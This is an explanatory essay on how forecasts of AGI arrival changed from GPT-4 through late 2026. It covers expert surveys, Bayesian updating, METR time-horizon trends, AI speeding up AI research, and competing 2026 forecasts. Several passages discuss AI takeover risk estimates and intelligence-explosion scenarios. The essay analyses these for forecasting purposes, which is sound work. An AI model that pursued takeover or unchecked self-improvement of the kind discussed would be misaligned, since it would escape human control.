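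Many others expressed alarm without giving a date. Fortune (2023) reported that soon after GPT-4's release, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio said in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* that he signed because of an "unexpected acceleration" and probably would not have done so a year earlier. On 30 May, hundreds of experts, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

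Critics replied that AI companies benefit when the public overestimates their products, and that speculation about extinction distracts from harm AI already causes. The larger problem for forecasting is that someone who expected AGI in 2070 could have sincerely signed the May statement. The signatures are therefore weak evidence about when the danger would come, though they are strong evidence that experts took it seriously.

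By spring 2023, Metaculus users' median forecast for the strong form of AGI, which requires robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions, was October 2031. A year earlier it had been mid-2057, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median for the weak form had moved from October 2042 to January 2026.

These forecasts did not fit together well. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) noticed that Metaculus users expected superintelligence about three and a half years after weak AGI, but strong AGI almost eight years after it. Another commenter extrapolated the falling medians in a straight line and found that, if they kept falling at the same rate as since the start of 2022, AGI would arrive on Halloween 2023. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision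 should make it immediately, so the extrapolation suggests that the forecasters had been too slow or that the trend was about to end, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### What AI researchers told the surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, once before ChatGPT and once after GPT-4. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people responded, 17% of those contacted. For the second survey, in October 2023, 2,778 responded, or 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Both times, the group asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

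Between the two surveys, the year by which the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the previous six years, it had moved by only one year. The 2023 forecast combines 1,714 answers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that ChatGPT's success surprised the experts as much as it did everybody else.

The exact dates are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked how likely the milestone was by then. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. The 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second, a larger difference than the whole shift between the surveys.

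The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made even more difference. Among the 774 people asked about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, almost seventy years after the date for every task. This gap makes little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that respondents to the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, and that some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

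But the wording cannot easily explain why the forecasts moved, since both surveys used the same questions and combined the answers in the same way. The date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164. The 2023 survey recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers. So researchers did come to expect AGI sooner, though it is hard to say what date they expected.

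*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another doubt by noting that, in a small set of historical predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The 2023 survey's estimate of 24 years fits this pattern, but the 2022 survey's estimate of 37 years does not, so habit alone cannot explain the change between them.

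Two other results make the shift look less dramatic. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but a researcher who had rethought the speed of progress should have changed more of these forecasts. In 2023, respondents still expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks in that survey.

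Researchers expected AGI sooner in 2023 than they had in 2022, but they did not think it more dangerous. In both years, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 5%.

### How large the change should have been

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how far evidence should change someone's expectations. Suppose that before GPT-4, a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that scaling up language models will lead to AGI within 15 years. She thinks a model with GPT-4's abilities would have a 60% chance of appearing by early 2023 if the hypothesis is true, and 20% if it is false.

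Imagine 100 possible worlds. The hypothesis is true in 20 of them, and a model like GPT-4 appears in 60% of those, which makes 12. It is false in the other 80, and such a model appears in 20% of those, which makes 16. Once GPT-4 exists, she knows she is in one of these 28 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 12 of them:

P(true | GPT-4) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

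Her estimate more than doubles, although she still thinks the hypothesis is more likely false than true. If no such model had appeared, the same reasoning would have lowered her estimate to 11%. If GPT-4's success is evidence for short timelines, a disappointing GPT-4 would have been evidence against them.

What drives the change is the ratio between the two likelihoods, here three to one. These numbers are invented, and reasonable people could choose very different ones:

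| Forecaster | Estimate before | Chance of GPT-4's abilities if true | Chance if false | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not expect such abilities so soon | 20% | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Thinks training on exam-like text explains much of the success | 20% | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| Expected such abilities from scaling, whether or not it leads to AGI | 20% | 90% | 85% | 21% |
| Already convinced that scaling leads to AGI | 80% | 90% | 60% | 86% |

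Bengio resembles the forecaster in the top row. He said on the WNYC Studios radio programme that most AI researchers had expected something like GPT-4's competence in perhaps 10 or 20 years. A large revision was reasonable for people with that expectation.

Sceptics of language models and people who had followed the scaling trends closely can both end up with a likelihood ratio near one. A sceptic may think that any system trained on most of the internet would do well in exams, even if the method could never produce AGI. That position is reasonable only if they held it beforehand. Someone who said in December 2022 that AI would never write the bar exam essays cannot fairly say in March 2023 that writing them is no evidence of progress towards AGI.

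Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose our forecaster doubles her odds because of ChatGPT, triples them because of GPT-4, and doubles them again because Hinton and Bengio have changed their minds. Her probability rises from 20% to 75%. But Hinton and Bengio were reacting to the same models she was, and somebody who has already used ChatGPT should find GPT-4 less surprising. If all this evidence together is only three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, her probability should rise only to 43%.

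### New evidence or late attention

Much of the movement that people associate with GPT-4 began before it. Hinton recorded the CBS interview on 1 March, two weeks before OpenAI released the model, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). On Metaculus, the median forecast for strong AGI fell from 2057 to 2040 by the end of October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That was about two-thirds of the year's total fall. Aaronson says in *On being wrong about AI* that he updated "hard" during the pandemic, when other people were still dismissing GPT-3 as no better than a 1960s chatbot.

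The forecaster Matthew Barnett gives the most candid account of revising a forecast in *Updating my AI timelines*, written after ChatGPT but before GPT-4. Barnett, who had offered bets against people with short timelines, moved to a median of 2047 for transformative AI. ChatGPT showed that language models could reason better than Barnett had thought, but Barnett attributed the surprise to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to major new abilities in GPT-3.5. Barnett had even built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, but had not trusted it. Barnett also changed the forecast because almost everybody else was moving in the same direction, though Barnett tried to discount this as a possible bandwagon.

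A popular argument at the time held that anyone who changed their expectations in 2023 should have done so years earlier, because the trend was already visible in GPT-3. A commenter in the Metaculus discussion makes the good counterpoint that, before the public could use these models, the excitement about them sounded just like the excitement about IBM's Watson, which had come to little. Trying the model was the only way to tell the difference, so although the evidence may have existed since 2020, most people had no good reason to believe it until they could use the models themselves.

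Expectations about AI changed in 2023 partly because GPT-4 was better than the trend implied and partly because people had ignored the trend. The first explanation implies that progress was speeding up, so forecasters should expect it to keep beating forecasts that assume the old speed. The second implies that earlier forecasts were wrong and needed correcting, perhaps by decades, but not that AI was progressing any faster than before. The evidence for the first is that GPT-4's essays and reasoning surprised even some experts, and for the second that its loss matched OpenAI's prediction.

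Longtermists who worked on AI had less reason than most people to be surprised by GPT-4, since many of them had for years taken seriously the chance that AGI would arrive early. For someone like Cotra, who had already moved her forecast earlier before ChatGPT, GPT-4 alone justified changing the forecast by perhaps a few percentage points. Any larger change in priorities needed support from the trend behind GPT-4 and evidence that the trend would last.

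## What progress since GPT-4 shows about the time left

As of December 2026, forecasters can extrapolate a trend from nearly four years of models newer than GPT-4. There is also evidence, mostly from 2026, that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If so, progress may be faster than the long-term trend.

### What developers added after GPT-4

Developers went on training larger models after GPT-4, but much of the later progress came from new ways of training and using them.

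In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. The model tries many times, and the program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. GPT-4 learned partly from people's ratings of its answers, but people rate slowly and may prefer an answer that only looks right.

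Developers also trained models to reason at length. Bubeck and colleagues noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 did sums far better when they told it to write out the steps. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out long chains of steps without being told to. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an existing chatbot model, and o1 solves hard problems by using more computation when it answers.

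A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. Early agents were poor at this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, sorted 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 agent by cause. In 12 of them, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. The same was true of only 2 of 32 failures by o1.

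Since GPT-4, methods other than training larger models on more text have also worked. This weakens the argument a sceptic could have made in 2023, that progress depended on a single method that would soon stop producing gains. One of the newer methods, reinforcement learning, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

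### Measuring progress in human working time

An exam stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and there is no obvious way to compare 90% on one exam with 60% on a harder one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids both problems by rating tasks according to how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

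Kwa and colleagues at METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files contains a list of commands, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial program run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips.

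METR timed the longer tasks by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them, with bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and for each agent METR fitted a curve to the results:

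p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's record. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

If β is 1 and h is 60 minutes, the agent should succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, came close to this pattern, with a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

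The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

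The table includes two later estimates from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and the November 2026 figure from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Between 5 and 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
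| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | Measured November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Growth then sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase every year.

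The recent entries in the table are much less certain than the early ones because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical error that had inflated some recent horizons by up to a quarter but hardly affected the older ones. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The new tasks in the November update were meant to fix this.

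A doubling time calculated from the last two rows would be unreliable, because the rows come from different sets of tasks. They imply almost eight months, while starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a little over four, but that calculation also mixes sets of tasks.

Cotra's own forecast shows how misleading a single measurement can be. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. November's figure of 27 hours makes her January forecast look quite good again, although it may understate progress because the tasks are harder.

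### Extending the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches some target length is:

months = log₂(target / 27) × months per doubling

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. The dates below count from November 2026.

| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
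|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | About 9 months (late summer 2027) | About 18 months (spring 2028) |
| One working year | 6.2 | About 22 months (autumn 2028) | About 43 months (mid-2030) |

Kwa and colleagues chose tasks of one working month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. An AI that could do such tasks might learn how a company works in the same way. In March 2025 they expected AI to reach this milestone between late 2028 and early 2031. They also calculated that if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, AI would probably reach it in 2027 or early 2028. Progress since then has been closer to that faster rate.

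The doubling time matters far more to these dates than the exact horizon today. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. Assuming a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 moves the working-year milestone by 21 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time more.

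A statistical check by Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, which is that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This made some of the growth around the time of GPT-4 easier to achieve, but it does not explain the speed of growth since 2025, because difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond half an hour.

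### Why growth may slow down or speed up

The doubling time has been steady so far, but it may not stay that way. Kwa and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning explained the faster growth from 2024, and that speed-up may have been a one-time gain. A company that uses very little of its computing power for a new kind of training can increase that amount enormously in a year or two. Once the new training takes up a large share of the company's computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total.

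Overall progress may also slow down. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025, the computing power used for the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold. Another such increase in the next few years would be very difficult because it would require building more chips, data centres and power stations. Better algorithms can partly make up for slower growth in computing power by getting more out of the same hardware.

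However, if AGI is coming at all, there is a mathematical reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point. An AI that could do everything an expert can, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall below half. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before then. This argument doesn't establish when that will happen, and someone who doubts that AGI is near has no reason to expect the curve to steepen soon.

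A more practical reason is that AI may take over part of the work of improving AI. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research would likely begin once models' time horizons reached tens of hours. Public models have now reached that range on METR's tasks.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A program can mark them, the instructions are complete, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. The environment changes only when the agent changes it, and there are no colleagues or rivals to deal with.

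To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a limited resource. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but agents improved just as much on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. Nobody can be sure that this holds for tasks as messy as real research.

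How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the work. When METR gave contractors five real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, so an employee who knows the project might finish a "27-hour task" in a few hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

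The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But choosing what to test next is a large part of AI research, so their weak judgement directly affects how soon AI could do that research by itself.

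### How much AI already helps AI companies

OpenAI publishes figures on how well agents do the work its researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 by October.

These figures measure effort, so the agents' success rate is a better guide to progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

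METR's curve allows a rough comparison with its own tasks. If β is 1 and a typical task in this group takes three hours, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work rose from about 0.9 hours in March to 2.6 hours in October. The October figure is a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks, which is about the gap to expect if the people OpenAI has in mind know their projects well and METR's contractors do not. The rise from March to October implies a doubling every 4.6 months. At that rate, the 50% horizon on real research tasks would reach a working month in early 2029, about a year and a half later than the fastest date in the table above.

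This calculation is fragile because researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some progress, and because OpenAI relies partly on AI to judge which tasks succeeded. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the 80% success rate instead and finds much slower growth between June and October than METR's trend suggests.

People also still direct much of the agents' work. Over the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

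The best outside evidence about the effect on progress comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

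Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

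The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with no change in the pace before or after it. With the internal models included, the acceleration looks continuous.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

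Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions, so there is good reason to take the estimate seriously. But a reader with only the public evidence should probably be less confident than METR that the figure is near two.

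In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The research feedback loop

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplies the speed of progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

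Each researcher's productivity must rise by more than that, because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose half of normal progress comes from training on more computing power and half from research. AI tools do not supply more chips, so to raise the total from 1 to 1.7, the research half has to grow from 0.5 to 1.2, or 2.4 times. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and if waiting for those experiments limits their results, their productivity has to rise even more. If results grow only with the square root of productivity, for example, each researcher has to become 5.8 times as productive.

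The proportions are invented, and AI could reduce the gain required by finding ways to run experiments with less computation. But the example shows how employees could honestly report being several times as productive while their company's models improve less than twice as fast.

The feedback loop starts when the better models that result from this research speed up the next round of research. Each further improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress keeps accelerating only if better models speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

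Suppose the first of ten equal improvements takes 12 months. If better models speed up research more than growing difficulty slows it, and each improvement takes 80% as long as the one before, all ten take about four and a half years instead of ten years, and the last takes less than two months. If growing difficulty has the larger effect and each improvement takes 10% longer than the one before, all ten take almost sixteen years, even though AI is helping throughout.

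An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of the first kind. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months. The rounds could not keep shrinking forever, since training runs take time and factories can make only so many chips. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and expects that work to become the main bottleneck.

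Researchers cannot tell from a single doubling of speed which effect is stronger. They would need to see whether the speed-up keeps growing as models improve, and METR has so far published only one such assessment, of one company. Until there are more, it is hard to say how much the feedback loop should change the extrapolated dates. The 3.6-month doubling time presumably already includes some of AI's help, because companies used AI to build the models that METR tested. A forecaster who halves that doubling time because AI has doubled the speed of research would be counting that help twice.

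## Why forecasts of AGI still differ by decades

Forecasters in 2026 have seen the same models and mostly the same measurements, yet some think AI will probably outperform the best human experts before 2030, while others expect AGI around 2050. Much of the gap arises because they are answering different questions. The rest is real disagreement, mainly about how far AI can speed up its own improvement.

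### The forecasts of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists by the institute's strict definition. That definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 80%. If this happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

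The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that "top-expert" AI will arrive before 2028, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

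These dates come from extending several trends. AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, would match that of the best human researchers by the end of 2027 if it kept improving linearly. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated also points to late 2027, while staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on data or reports from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

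Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks superintelligence could come very soon. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of it within a year if development does not slow. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year, in which AI systems gain control over the future against human wishes, is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

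Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano had changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

Others are more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that an intelligence explosion in the next three years is 10 to 20% likely. The latest Metaculus figure in the table comes from 80,000 Hours (2026).

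| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Survey |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Survey |
| Metaculus users | January 2026 | Strong AGI, including robotic skills | Median November 2033 | Pooled predictions |
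| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Trends and a model |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and a model |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | Judgement |

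The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, so its members might well give earlier dates now. The Metaculus forecast is even older.

### How one group changed its mind

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) lists past forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's members. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they mean roughly AI at the level of top experts. The April 2026 row subtracts a year and a half because they later said their medians had moved by that much.

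| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (Kokotajlo early in the year, Lifland in July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

GPT-4 probably helped to lower Lifland's forecast, which fell by 12 years between mid-2022 and early 2024. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why it fell but names GPT-4 as a likely reason. GPT-4 did not change the forecast of Kokotajlo, whose median had already reached 2027 in December 2022.

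Both moved later during 2025, largely because they found mistakes in their own model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model behind *AI 2027* had, with typical settings, put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The revised model put it in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research along the way, since the old model had left out that improvements get harder to find. Three other changes added about a year each: revised estimates of how time horizons grow, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need.

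Several newspapers reported this as a long postponement of a prediction for 2027, but they compared an old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. One of them described the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

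The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

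By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If s is the current speed-up, the method assumes that s − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers altogether. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling every five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives:

months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (s − 1))

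With s at 2, this gives 21 months, or spring 2028. If AI were speeding programmers up by only 30%, the result would be 30 months, or early 2029. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay the date from spring 2028 to early 2030. The doubling time therefore affects the date more than today's speed-up does. Kokotajlo estimated the doubling time partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own productivity.

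METR's report on Anthropic then changed the whole group's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion. Some of their new dates come from the same model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, so those dates deserve less trust than the simple extrapolations.

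### Different milestones

A superhuman AI researcher, a top-expert AI, and AGI as the panel defines it could arrive years apart. For example, the panel counts only systems on sale, so an AI company could use a superhuman AI researcher privately long before the panel's date.

Mowshowitz lists other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has some effect on the physical world, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until everyone is dead. Two people who agree about what will happen could give very different dates if one means the point of no return and the other means a visible takeover.

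The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible. The panel had to allow for war, regulation and anything else that might delay AGI. Someone who expected governments to stop AI development in 2027 could accept the AI Futures Project's forecast and still give the panel a date in the 2040s.

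Forecasters disagree much less about when AI will reach a given near-term milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. These experts therefore expect about twenty years between that milestone and AGI, whereas Kokotajlo expects a few years at most.

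### What the wording adds

The panel's question leaves it to the panellists to decide whether AGI exists, as the 2022 tournament left it to Nick Bostrom. A forecaster therefore has to predict other people's opinions as well as progress in AI. If half the panel are slow to accept that a system qualifies, the question will resolve later even though the technology was not delayed.

The median of 2050 is also easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a rough forecast without that condition:

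| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date. But a one-in-five chance by 2039 is very different from predicting that AGI is decades away.

Wording had an even larger effect in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where forecasts differed by decades depending on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations.

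### The disagreement that remains

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave different odds for the same milestone, AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil thinks they disagree mainly about how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is, in which AI systems improve AI with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil considers the evidence for this too weak to justify high confidence.

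Even the AI Futures Project was unsure whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in AI progress. Its December 2025 model considered what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research if only the AI's research taste kept improving. In the typical case, each doubling of the AI's usefulness as a researcher took 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone did not cause an explosion. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. More chips and better coding could still speed up progress, but whether the result was an explosion or a slow climb depended on a few uncertain numbers.

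Forecasts also differ because forecasters have different intuitions. Kokotajlo and Lifland built the model together but still disagreed about when the automated coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project explains that this was largely because Kokotajlo felt that rapid progress in coding pointed to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

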